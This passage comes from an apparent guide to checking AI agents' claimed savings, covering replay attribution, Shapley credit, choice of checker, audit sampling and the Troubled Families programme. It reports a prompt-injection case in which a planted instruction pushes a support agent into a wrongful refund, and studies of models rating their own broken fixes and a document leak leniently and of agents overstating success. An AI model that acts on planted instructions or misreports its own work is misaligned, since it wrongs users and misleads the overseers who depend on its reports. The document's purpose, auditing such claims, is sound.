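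That was roughly the result. The improvements saved 17 million British thermal units a year per home, while the engineering model had projected 56 million. The researchers confirmed from job reports that contractors had installed the improvements, so the shortfall didn't come from missing work. They also measured indoor temperatures in several hundred homes to check whether people had used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer, and found no significant difference.

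Fowlie and colleagues also estimated the saving without using the random encouragement. A simple regression on the same households gave about 10%, half the experimental figure. The two estimates needn't agree, because they describe somewhat different groups of these households, but the gap shows how uncertain a single non-experimental figure can be. Even so, a rough estimate can be enough to reject a very optimistic claim. Both estimates were far below the projected 46% cut in natural gas use, which accounted for nearly all the expected savings.

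The study also gives a measure of free-riding for the encouragement, though not for the insulation. About 1% of households took part without any encouragement, so around 15% of the weatherised homes in the encouraged group would have been weatherised anyway. An outreach team that took credit for all the weatherised homes in that group would overstate its effect.

How long the savings lasted made less difference than it did for the idle servers. The improvements' expected lifetimes ranged from three years for a furnace tune-up to 20 for attic insulation, with an average of 16 when weighted by savings. The researchers assumed that each home would keep saving about $233 a year and calculated what this was worth over 10, 16 and 20 years at three discount rates. The results ranged from $1,428 to about $3,500, against an average upfront cost of $4,585. The researchers couldn't say exactly what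 the improvements were worth, but the energy savings didn't cover the cost under any of these assumptions.

### When to give a range, or no figure

A range like that is often the best a company can do. Roth and colleagues describe one of several ways to calculate it, starting from the false savings in earlier months. The checker assumes that without the agent, the two groups would later have diverged by no more than M times their largest earlier divergence, which was $6,800 in the cloud example. With M = 1, the agent's account saved between $53,200 and $66,800 a month, and with M = 2, between $46,400 and $73,600. A full calculation would widen these ranges to allow for chance in the earlier figures. The saving would reach zero only if the divergence was nearly nine times as large as any seen before, so someone who doubts the saving has to name an event that could have caused such a large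 divergence.

Two comparison groups can also set the limits. Suppose some of the comparison accounts run customer-facing systems, and their bills fell by 10%, from $180,000 to $162,000. The rest run internal systems, and their bills fell by 5%, from $120,000 to $114,000. If the agent's account runs a mixture of both, its bill would probably have fallen by between 5% and 10% without the agent's work. That puts the expected bill between $450,000 and $475,000, and the saving between $50,000 and $75,000. The range holds only if the account lies between the two groups, so the checker should be able to explain why it does.

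For a single action, the range can come from what might plausibly have happened without it. Shutting down the idle servers saved $80,000 if the clean-up would have run on time, and $480,000 if the company would have cancelled it and left the servers running for a year. If the only evidence for the clean-up is a calendar entry, the report should give both figures and the assumption behind each. Reporting the midpoint, $280,000, would be worse than reporting either figure, because it isn't based on any particular account of what would have happened.

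Sometimes even a range would be guesswork. If the company moved the account to cheaper hardware in the same week that the agent started, and no other account made that move, neither a comparison group nor the account's history can separate their effects. A range would also be guesswork if the method finds equally large savings in months before the agent started, or if no mixture of other accounts resembles the agent's. A more complicated statistical model won't help, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

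In that case, the records confirm that the agent did the work and that the bill fell, but nobody can estimate how much of the fall the agent caused. The agent may still have saved money. If it is still running, the company can randomise the agent's next actions and measure their effect, but this won't reveal the effect of its past actions.

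## Tracing a result to particular actions and dividing the credit

The comparison with other accounts put April's saving at $60,000, but that figure includes the effect of an engineer's work on the same account, and some of the agent's own steps may have achieved nothing. Replay can test the agent's steps one at a time, if someone can restore the run to an earlier point, change one action and continue from there. Dividing the saving between the agent and the engineer requires a rule, and reasonable rules produce different splits.

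### Rerunning the agent from one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step that made an agent fail. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund command only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though it looks like the cause of the failure. Asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the step at fault works badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

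Shah's tool tests a step by rerunning it:

1. It restores exactly what the agent had in front of it before the step, including its instructions, tool descriptions and message history.
2. The same model chooses again. Its choices are partly random, so it may do something else this time.
3. The agent carries on to the end, making every later choice afresh.
4. The tool repeats this many times and counts how often the bad result occurs.
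5. It compares that share with the original run and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

The tool can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on. The user supplies the rule that scores the outcome, so they can use the same procedure to look for the cause of a success.

### Why an irrelevant step can seem to matter

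Suppose the support agent gives in to the planted instruction 40% of the time. These invented figures show what 100 reruns from each step would typically produce:

| Step chosen again | Wrongful refunds in 100 reruns | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 | 60 points |
| Decide whether to refund | 40 | 60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 | 0 |

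The lookup had nothing to do with the refund. But every rerun from the lookup also includes a new decision, and the agent decides correctly in 60 of them, so the lookup appears to have the same effect as the decision.

Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. Choosing again at a later step no longer rescues the run. In this example, the method correctly picks the decision. More reruns narrow the interval. For the true share, 40 refunds in 100 reruns give an interval of about 31% to 50%, while 4 in 10 give 17% to 69%.

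Shah tested the tool on small artificial processes with known causes. In a three-step process where the middle step decided the result, the tool picked the middle step. In another, the result was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The published figures imply that each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when chosen again. Choosing both again would leave a 9% chance of a bad result (0.3 × 0.3), so together they account for 91% of the original failure.

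Testing one step at a time double-counts here, because rerunning from the earlier step also redraws the later one. The effect is 0.91 when rerunning from the earlier step and 0.70 when rerunning from the later step alone, which adds up to 1.61. Shah's tool therefore also estimates Shapley values, which came out at 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, for a total of 0.909.

These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are few and simple, but a real run can have hundreds of steps. Shah's demonstrations also used mocked tools, which return prepared results without changing any real system. A hosted model can answer the same request differently even at the setting that should remove randomness, so some of the variation between reruns comes from the computers that serve the model.

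### Holding later luck fixed

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) deals with the irrelevant-step problem differently, by reusing the original run's random draws for all later steps. A step that affects nothing then always shows an effect of exactly zero, because nothing else has changed.

Mahale compared the two approaches on an artificial chain of four steps. A retrieval step comes out as 0 or 1, and a later step that carries out the decision copies it 90% of the time. The final score is the average of the two. The other two steps affect nothing. In a run where both important steps came out as 1, the effects were:

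| Step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later luck held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| Carrying out | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random draws, the first irrelevant step has exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. Reusing the same draws separates the two steps, but a measured effect of zero still doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the last step takes the opposite value from the retrieval. If the retrieval changes from 1 to 0 in such a run, the last step changes from 0 to 1. The score, which is their average, stays at one half, so the retrieval shows no effect even though it changed both parts of the score.

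Shah's rule and Mahale's method often choose different steps. On 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule always picked the step that carried out the decision, but in 52 of those runs the retrieval had the largest effect with luck held fixed. Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong, because Shah's rule finds where the result was settled and Mahale's method finds the step that made the difference. But with enough reruns, Shah's rule will pick a late step with a tiny effect over an earlier one with a large effect, as it did here. Someone who wants to know where most of the value came from should look at the effect sizes too.

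Both methods miss the effect of an action the agent always takes, because they compare the action with whatever else the agent might have done. If an agent deletes idle servers every time it sees them, letting it choose again always leads to the same deletion, and the measured effect is zero however much money the deletion saved. Mahale describes such a zero as "the absence of a measurement". To credit the agent for such an action, the checker has to force an alternative, such as leaving the servers alone.

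### Correcting or deleting a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by replacing it with a better one. For each step of a failed run, a model proposes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

Only 201 of those repairs, all on programming tasks, were tested by running the corrected version. The other 354, on mathematics, web-search and medical questions, are weaker evidence because a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

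A successful correction also doesn't show that the original step caused the failure. Writing the right answer into the last step would fix almost any failed run, wherever the mistake was. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that asked the model to improve its own answer, without looking for a responsible step, repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with CausalFlow's 41.2%. The simpler method made larger edits, so CausalFlow may still be better for finding out what to fix.

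Impact claims are usually about successes, so the natural test is to delete a step and see whether the run still succeeds. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *TrajEvolve* with agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. They removed one step, along with any later actions that became impossible without it, and ran the rest unchanged. If the task still succeeded, the step was redundant. A company could use the same test on a report that lists 20 actions if it has a copy of the system to run them on.

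If the task fails when a step is deleted, the step may still have been unnecessary. In one example, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The detour was unnecessary, but deleting only the return trip leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails.

The test also can't measure the value of steps that only gather information. Suppose a cloud agent reads a usage report and then deletes 50 idle servers. If the replay skips the reading step, all 50 deletions still happen, so the step appears worthless, even though the agent needed the report to identify which servers to delete. Wen and colleagues simply label all such steps as necessary.

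### Cheaper signals of which steps mattered

Replay takes a lot of computation, so developers who train agents often score each step with less demanding methods. They may have a second model judge the steps, or use a formula based on the probability that the agent's own model assigns to each action. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who wrote *From Reasoning to Agentic*) checked such scores against replay for an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

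The first version of the paper concluded that none of the scores found the important steps better than chance. The formula's scores mostly tracked how likely the model was to produce the action anyway, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), so predictable actions tended to score high whether or not they helped.

The revised version is more cautious. It reports a weak positive relationship (0.114) between the judge's scores and the replayed effects. When the agent took a different action at a step chosen using the scores, it succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than when it repeated the original action there. However, trying a different action might help at many steps, and the scores' advantage over the same procedure at randomly chosen steps was only 3.33 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show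 that the scores are useful, though they may be.

Zhang also tested whether replay gives consistent results, using 27,520 reruns covering 172 decisions. Two separate sets of reruns agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.736) but poorly on their order (0.330). Only three of the 172 effects clearly differed from zero, which helps explain the gap. A few large effects can produce a high correlation while the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. A checker might therefore be able to use replay to find the action that mattered most, but not to rank the rest reliably.

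A zero from only a few reruns means even less. In the first version, Zhang ran the original action and each of four alternatives at least three times. At many steps every run failed, which ruled out only differences in success rate of more than 63 percentage points.

### Saving and forking a simulated business

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which an agent starts with $80,000 and runs an import and export shop for 30 days. The agent buys from suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and applies for permits while competing with 60 programmed sellers. The products and prices come from real listings on the wholesale site Alibaba.com.

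The simulator can save a business on any day and continue it from that point in several ways. It restores the model's context (everything the model could see), the files in its workspace, and the exact state of the market. The market was easy to restore because it fits in a database. The context was harder, and logs and files alone weren't enough to restore it.

In one experiment, Pan and colleagues used these forks to search for better results. Every five days, they continued each of two saved businesses in three ways and kept the best two of the six. The final business was worth $108,878. When they selected every day instead, it was worth $93,111, slightly less than the best of six uninterrupted runs. They attribute this to decisions taking time to pay off, so the business that looks best after a day is often not the best in the end.

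That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Ordinary runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about $51,000, more than three times the gap between the two searches. Across all 15 models, 35.2% of the variation in final results came from differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same market. If a checker forks a business and runs each branch only once, the difference between the results may therefore be mostly luck.

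The length of each fork also matters for the cloud bill. A fork that ended a week after the agent deleted the finance department's server would have shown only the saving, because the harm didn't appear until the department needed its monthly report.

Pan and colleagues also traced money through the simulator's accounts to the decisions behind it. When import tariffs suddenly rose, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the new rate, paused sales to the United States, and reopened them with the buyer paying the tariff. The order linked to that decision earned $2,136.48. An agent running on MiniMax M2.5 reopened the route without checking the new rate and lost $34.15 on its order. The same method can separate good and bad decisions within one run. One agent priced a product for a 31.5% margin, but underestimated delivery costs for another and priced it for a 37.0% loss.

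This tracing helps find mistakes, but it doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. The order earned $2,136.48, but a simpler pricing rule might have earned nearly as much from the same customer. To measure what the decision added, someone would have to return to the day of the tariff change, try the simpler rule, and run both versions forward several times.

### When nobody can rewind the world

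A real company has no saved copy of its state on 28 March. It can't unsend an email to a supplier, and its customers, prices and engineers have since changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks counterfactual replay above other evidence of what a step contributed, but notes that hidden conditions, irreversible actions and changing outside services limit replay. A text log can't reconstruct any of these.

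The company can still replay the agent's decisions without carrying them out, although this won't show how they affected the bill. For example, it could restore what the agent saw before choosing which servers to delete, disable the delete command and ask it to choose 100 times. If the agent picks the finance department's server 90 times, it has a habit that the company needs to correct, but if it picks that server only three times, the original choice was probably bad luck.

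The company can also recalculate whatever follows fixed rules. Adding the deleted servers back to April's usage and applying the supplier's price list gives the $40,000 gross saving. But this calculation doesn't show what the engineers would have done without the agent. For future actions, the company can learn that better by carrying out a random share of the agent's proposals than by any replay.

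Replaying even the decisions requires records that many companies don't keep. Mahale proposes 12 requirements, and these matter most for the cloud agent:

| Record | Why a replay needs it | In the cloud example |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the steps and what each one used | To hold the earlier steps fixed | The deletion followed a usage report |
| Full inputs and outputs | To restore what the agent saw | The report as it stood on 28 March |
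| The source of each random draw | To hold later luck fixed | A key tied to the run and the step, not to the text |
| Model, software and hardware versions | To separate the agent's variation from the system's | The exact model that chose the servers |
| Whether each tool's actions are reversible | To stop a replay from repeating the damage | The delete command, marked irreversible |
| Outside information and when the agent read it | To avoid comparing two different situations | Prices and the server list on that day |

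Recording the key for the random draws takes no extra work if the developers plan for it, but nobody can add it after the run. Mahale also wants a fixed rule to determine the outcome, because a model that scores the outcome adds its own variation. No company has tried the full list yet. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether existing monitoring tools identify the steps that matter, but had no live system to run it on.

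The law doesn't fill the gap. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems, such as decisions on credit. The duty to log what those systems do starts only in December 2027. Companies will then have to keep the logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation. For most kinds of system, the Act doesn't specify the minimum that the logs must contain.

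A simulator can replace the real world in a replay only if it includes whatever would have changed the result. For the cloud bill, it must include the engineers, the automatic clean-up and costs in other accounts, as well as the supplier's prices. If it left out the clean-up at the end of May, we would credit the agent with $480,000 for deletions worth $80,000.

Pan and colleagues tested their simulator by comparing sensible strategies with careless ones. A strategy that covered all costs and adjusted prices in response to sales ended with $144,069 on average. A very high fixed markup ended with $93,806, and selling close to the purchase price ended with $35,697. These results show that sensible behaviour earns more in the simulator, but not that a real shop would earn the same amounts.

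The company should check the simulator's dollar amounts against real results. It could start by comparing simulated bills with the invoices for months when no agent was working. An earlier experiment is an even better test. In the invented trial of 200 idle servers, people and the automatic clean-up deleted 30 of the 100 that the company had left running. If the simulator removes only five of those 100 in a month, the company would credit the agent with 95 of every 100 deletions instead of about 70, so it should correct the simulator before using it to value deletions.

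### Dividing $60,000

Suppose the agent alone would have saved $40,000 a month on its account and the engineer alone $30,000. Together they saved $60,000, because $10,000 of the engineer's savings would have come from deleting idle servers that were also on the agent's list.

Removing each contributor in turn, known as leave-one-out, credits the agent with $30,000 ($60,000 − $30,000) and the engineer with $20,000 ($60,000 − $40,000). That leaves $10,000 credited to neither. This method applies the but-for test to dollar amounts, so it has the same problem with overlapping causes. Adding the solo savings gives $70,000, which counts the shared servers twice. If the agent and the engineer each listed their servers by name, the overlap would be easy to see.

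The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the two could have joined. Write v for the saving that a group achieves:

- If the agent comes first, it adds v(agent) = $40,000, and the engineer then adds $60,000 − $40,000 = $20,000.
- If the engineer comes first, the engineer adds v(engineer) = $30,000, and the agent then adds $60,000 − $30,000 = $30,000.

The agent's share is therefore ½ × ($40,000 + $30,000) = $35,000, and the engineer's is ½ × ($20,000 + $30,000) = $25,000. Each keeps the saving that only they would have made, and they split the shared $10,000 equally. With n contributors, the general formula is

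φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include contributor i, and |S| is the number of members in the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

Other rules also divide the full $60,000:

| Rule | Agent | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
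| Solo savings | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Shared savings go to whoever acted first (here, the agent) | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| In proportion to solo savings | $34,286 | $25,714 | $60,000 |
| Shapley value | $35,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only his rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same to every group get the same share, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's share of two separate savings combined is the sum of its shares of each. These conditions are attractive, but a company doesn't have to accept them. It might reasonably think that the engineer, who was already on the payroll, should come first in every order. The agent's share is then $30,000, which is also what the company would lose if it switched the agent off and kept the engineer.

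The division of credit also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose neither the agent nor the engineer would have saved anything without a cost dashboard that another team had built. If the dashboard counts as a third contributor, its Shapley value is $31,667, the agent's is $16,667 and the engineer's is $11,667. The agent's credit falls by more than half, although its work and the company's savings are the same.

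The savings that go into the formula are matters of fact, and the company may get them wrong. It observed only the month in which both were working, so it has to estimate what each would have saved alone, ideally from the agent's recorded proposals and the engineer's earlier task list. If the engineer alone would have saved $50,000 instead of $30,000, the agent's Shapley share drops to $25,000. Anyone disputing the division should check that estimate before arguing about the rule.

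### Leave-one-out in teams of agents

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with team size. With five agents, leave-one-out requires testing six versions of the team, the full one and one without each member. An exact Shapley value requires testing all 32 possible combinations.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra work is worthwhile in *Agents That Matter*. They built teams of four to six agents for planning, office work, web research and programming, and compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value and two related methods. On average, leave-one-out ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for).

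Leave-one-out did much worse on the office tasks, where the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.50. Two agents in that team had the same role, so removing either one made little difference while the other remained. Leave-one-out gave most of the team almost no credit, but the Shapley value also covered smaller teams, where those agents were useful.

Two methods can also rank contributors similarly but credit them with different amounts. In the cloud example, both methods rank the agent above the engineer, but leave-one-out credits each of them with $5,000 less. Leave-one-out is a good, quick way to decide which agent to improve first, but it divides money poorly when contributors overlap.

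Lu and colleagues also tried a method that takes even less computation, in which a model reads about the team's work and predicts what the result would have been without one or more of the agents. On the planning tasks, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions that the smaller team would succeed when it failed. A company that asks a model what would have happened without its agent could easily get the same kind of wrong answer.

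The same model can deserve credit on one measure and blame on another. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues swapped the model behind one agent at a time and measured both diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The specialist agent's original model helped accuracy slightly, but replacing it gave the largest improvement in ethics. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy, while removing the three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. Credit therefore also depends on whether the comparison removes an agent or gives its job to a different model.

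## Choosing who checks, how much to check and what to pay for

Somebody has to carry out all these checks, and the people who know most about an agent's work often gain from a large figure. A vendor holds the fullest logs, for example, but may also take a share of the savings. Each possible checker has a different weakness:

| Checker | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Has the records in front of it and costs almost nothing | Judges its own work leniently |
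| Another copy of the model | Cheap, fast and able to start afresh | Expects work like its own to succeed |
| A different model | May notice what the first one missed | May make the same mistakes |
| The operating team | Knows what it was going to do anyway | Shares the credit, or looks bad for having missed the saving |
| The vendor | Knows the agent and holds its logs | Earns more when the saving looks larger |
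| An outside auditor | Has no stake in the result | Slow, expensive and dependent on other people's records |

### Models reviewing their own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* tested how ten models judged identical actions that appeared in different places in a conversation. In one version, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it in the same reply or in the next one.

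In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software faults, and the researchers ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked. When a model rated the fixes in a new conversation, it scored a random working fix above a random broken one 99% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This fell to 92% when the model rated its own fix in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. In those two cases the ratings were more lenient, mainly for the broken fixes.

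In some code, the researchers also planted comments that led models to write insecure fixes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a fix when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Moving the records into a new conversation largely avoids a model's bias towards its own code. Telling the model who had written the code changed its average scores by only about half a point out of ten, and giving it more time to reason didn't reliably help. Models were much less lenient towards other models' code, so a self-review prompt that works well on a fixed set of old examples may work worse on the agent's own output, and a company could easily miss the problem. The experiments used short, simple conversations,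 so the size of the bias after days of work is unknown.

### A fresh copy still expects success

Starting the reviewer in a new conversation removes one bias but doesn't make its judgments reliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not change it or see the test results.

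| Model | Solutions that worked | Reviewer's average estimate | Estimate when told to look for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers were also barely better than chance at telling good solutions from bad ones. They ranked a working solution above a broken one between 51% and 58% of the time, compared with 99% in the other experiment. Their tasks were harder, which probably explains much of that gap.

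Asking the reviewer to look for faults lowered its estimates by up to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary reviewer judged a one-line change sensible and put its chance of success at 85%. The fault-finding reviewer found that a later function would drop the new information and put the chance at 25%, and the change did fail.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally, so they distinguished the two no better than before. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. A company should therefore ask the reviewer for faults and investigate the ones it names, but give little weight to its percentage estimate. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of date.

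Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee a stricter check. In a smaller test, the GPT model rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Agreement between models can also mislead. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an extra checker adds discriminating power only if it can tell apart cases that the existing checkers can't. Checking an invoice is more likely to separate such cases than having a third model read the same transcript.

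### What models are good for

Despite these results, models should do much of the checking, because they can read everything. A model can do 1,000 reviews for $520, at $0.52 each. If a person spent half an hour on each report at $60 an hour, the same work would cost $30,000. Reports leave out most of what an agent did, so the checker also has to read the log. Few companies could pay people to do that for every session.

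Models do better with narrow questions. FaithDetector, for example, did better by checking coding reports one claim at a time. A suitable question is whether the transcript contains a command to delete a particular server, and how the system replied. Models are poorly suited to judging whether the agent saved money, because that requires predicting what would have happened without an agent, and Lu and colleagues found that models often get this wrong.

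A sensible arrangement is for a model in a new conversation to check every report against the log, and for a person outside the team to check the invoices and the counterfactual for the larger claims. The operating team should supply its task lists and clean-up schedules from before the agent started, but it shouldn't decide how much credit the agent gets. If a vendor's fee depends on the answer, an outside auditor is worth paying for. The contract has to give the auditor a right to the records, or the auditor may be unable to verify the claims, just as GAO couldn't reproduce most of the savings DOGE claimed from grants.

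### How many claims to check

Suppose a share p of an agent's claims is false and the company checks n of them at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true claim, so the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of the claims are false, 29 checks miss them all with probability 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The company therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer errors need more checks:

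| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a fraction p of the claims are false, the company needs about 3/p random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If 29 random checks find none, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the claims are false, but it can't conclude that all of them are true.

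The formula assumes that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample. If the checker recognises only half of them, p effectively drops from 10% to 5%, and the company needs 59 checks instead of 29. The formula also assumes a large number of claims. With only 50 claims, five of them false, 22 checks are enough, because each true claim checked raises the share of false claims among the rest. The company should draw the sample after the reports are in, so that nobody can prepare the chosen claims more carefully than the others.

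Large claims need more frequent checks because a random sample can easily miss most of the money. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims worth $1 million in total, one for $505,000 and 99 for $5,000 each. A random sample of 29 claims has a 71% chance of missing the $505,000 one. The company can avoid this by checking every claim above a certain amount and sampling the rest.

The company can base the threshold on the cost of a check. If a check costs $600 and a tenth of claims are entirely false, the average check pays for itself only on claims above $6,000. The company should still check some smaller claims at random. Otherwise a vendor could split one large claim into many small ones, or learn that nobody checks claims of $5,000.

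### When overclaiming pays

Suppose an unsupported claim earns G if it passes and costs F if someone catches it, which happens with probability q. The average gain from making the claim is

(1 − q)G − qF.

This is positive unless the penalty F exceeds G(1 − q)/q, where G is the gain and q is the share of claims the company checks multiplied by the share of false claims that a check catches. If the company checks a fifth of the claims with a method that catches half of the false ones, q is 10%, and the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain.

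In the invented cloud example, suppose the vendor takes 20% of reported savings. It would earn $5,000 a month from its claim to have saved $25,000 a month on storage by moving files that never moved. If the vendor has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $45,000 to make such a claim unprofitable on average. If the company checks every claim of that size and recognises 90% of the false ones, a penalty of $556 is enough. The company and the vendor will usually find it easier to agree on better checking than on a huge penalty.

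Many contracts only require the vendor to repay the money. F is then zero, and overclaiming is profitable however often the company checks, as long as some false claims pass. (The vendor may still fear for its reputation.) But a heavy penalty for every error would be unfair to a vendor that makes an honest mistake about cause, and might discourage it from claiming real savings. The contract could reserve penalties for claims that contradict records the vendor already had, such as the rejected storage command, and require only repayment when the dispute is about what would have happened without the agent.

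Penalties also don't deter accurate reports of savings that would have happened anyway. A vendor can choose the accounts whose bills are most likely to fall and truthfully report that they fell. To avoid paying for those savings, the company should choose the accounts itself, base the fee on the difference from a holdout, and count every account in the agreement, including those where costs rose.

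The same calculation applies to training rewards, but only roughly, because it describes average scores and not how a model learns from them. Suppose a grader gives one point to any report that looks successful and recognises 10% of the false ones. If admitting failure earns nothing, the penalty for a recognised falsehood has to exceed nine points. If an honest admission earns half a point, the penalty only has to exceed four. But if admissions earn too much, the agent may stop attempting hard tasks, and large penalties could reinforce vague claims that the grader can't check. Graders that recognise more false reports would reduce the need for both large penalties and credit for admissions.

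### Paying councils for "turned around" families

England's Troubled Families programme paid for reported results. After riots in August 2011, the prime minister promised to turn around the lives of 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), the government set aside £448 million and paid councils up to £4,000 per family, partly in advance and partly for results.

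A family counted as "turned around" if an adult moved off benefits into continuous work, or if the family met targets for school attendance, antisocial behaviour and youth crime. For example, antisocial behaviour had to fall by 60% in six months. Councils reported the results themselves and didn't have to show that an improvement lasted.

By May 2015 councils had reported success for 116,654 families, or 98.9% of the target of 117,910. This doesn't give the success rate, because the government had encouraged councils to work with more families than their target in case some didn't improve, but didn't collect the number of extra families or failures. A council could therefore reach 100% of its target by working with extra families and reporting only the successes.

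Officials checked 2,367 claims and found that 115, about 5%, were invalid. They asked the councils concerned to review their other claims, and those reviews found 214 more invalid ones. The councils had to pay the money back, so F was close to zero. The checks covered whether the family was eligible and had met the targets, but not whether the programme was the reason it had met them.

The government also announced that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. It had multiplied £11,200, the average fall in public spending per family in seven areas, by the 105,671 families helped so far. The National Audit Office pointed out that this was a gross figure, which left out the cost of the programme and made no allowance for savings that would have happened anyway. Families joined because of recent trouble, as Camden's patients joined after a hospital stay, so some improvement was likely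 even without help.

*National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) compared participants with similar families who fell just short of the entry criteria. It used data from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the families in the programme, and found no consistent evidence of an effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare. A few estimates were statistically significant, but some pointed towards improvement and others towards harm, as would be expected by chance in several hundred tests.

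The researchers warned that their results alone could not prove that the programme had no effect, because the data had serious gaps and they followed families for only 12 to 18 months. A separate survey also found no clear effect on those outcomes, but found that families had become more confident.

*The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, from the evaluators' institute, NIESR, explains that the two sets of figures don't contradict each other because the payment data counted all good outcomes, while the evaluation estimated the net number.

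The government's reply, in the Department for Communities and Local Government's *The first Troubled Families Programme 2012 to 2015* (2016), stressed the poor data and the short follow-up. It also argued that some comparison families had probably received similar help, because councils had begun to use the same methods more widely. That objection is reasonable, since such help would hide part of any effect. The department also thought it unlikely that families with so many problems would have improved without extra support.

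Its answer on payment is weaker. The department said that it had allowed for improvements that would have happened anyway by paying only about 40% of the estimated cost, and only for five-sixths of the families claimed. That limited what the government spent, but councils still had an incentive to claim for families that were already improving. A council that spent the estimated £10,000 on a family got back at most £4,000, and it could receive the same amount for a family already improving while spending very little. The department replied that councils had a stronger reason to do the work properly, because families with fewer problems would need fewer council services.

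According to the trade publication Public Sector Executive, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the payments had encouraged some councils to rush families through the programme and to claim for families they hadn't originally identified. *Troubled Families* (Foster, 2017) reports that the department agreed to review the payments and stopped using the phrase "turned around". The department also promised two spot checks per council, including interviews with staff. Jonathan Portes, one of the evaluators, objected that councils would still mostly measure the results they were paid for.

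The second phase, which began in 2015, has better evidence. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) compared families in the programme with a matched group. About two years after joining, 1.7% of the children in the programme were in care, compared with 2.5% in the matched group. Fewer adults and young people received custodial sentences, but there was no clear effect on employment. The ministry estimated that each £1 spent produced £2.28 of benefits, or £1.94 excluding a possible effect on unemployment benefit.

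These results suggest that the second phase did some good, though they don't show that the first did. Nobody assigned families at random, and the ministry that ran the programme also led the evaluation, with advice from outside academics. A later government summary, *Supporting Families Programme evaluation 2015 to 2020* (2022), says it is still unknown which local approaches worked best.

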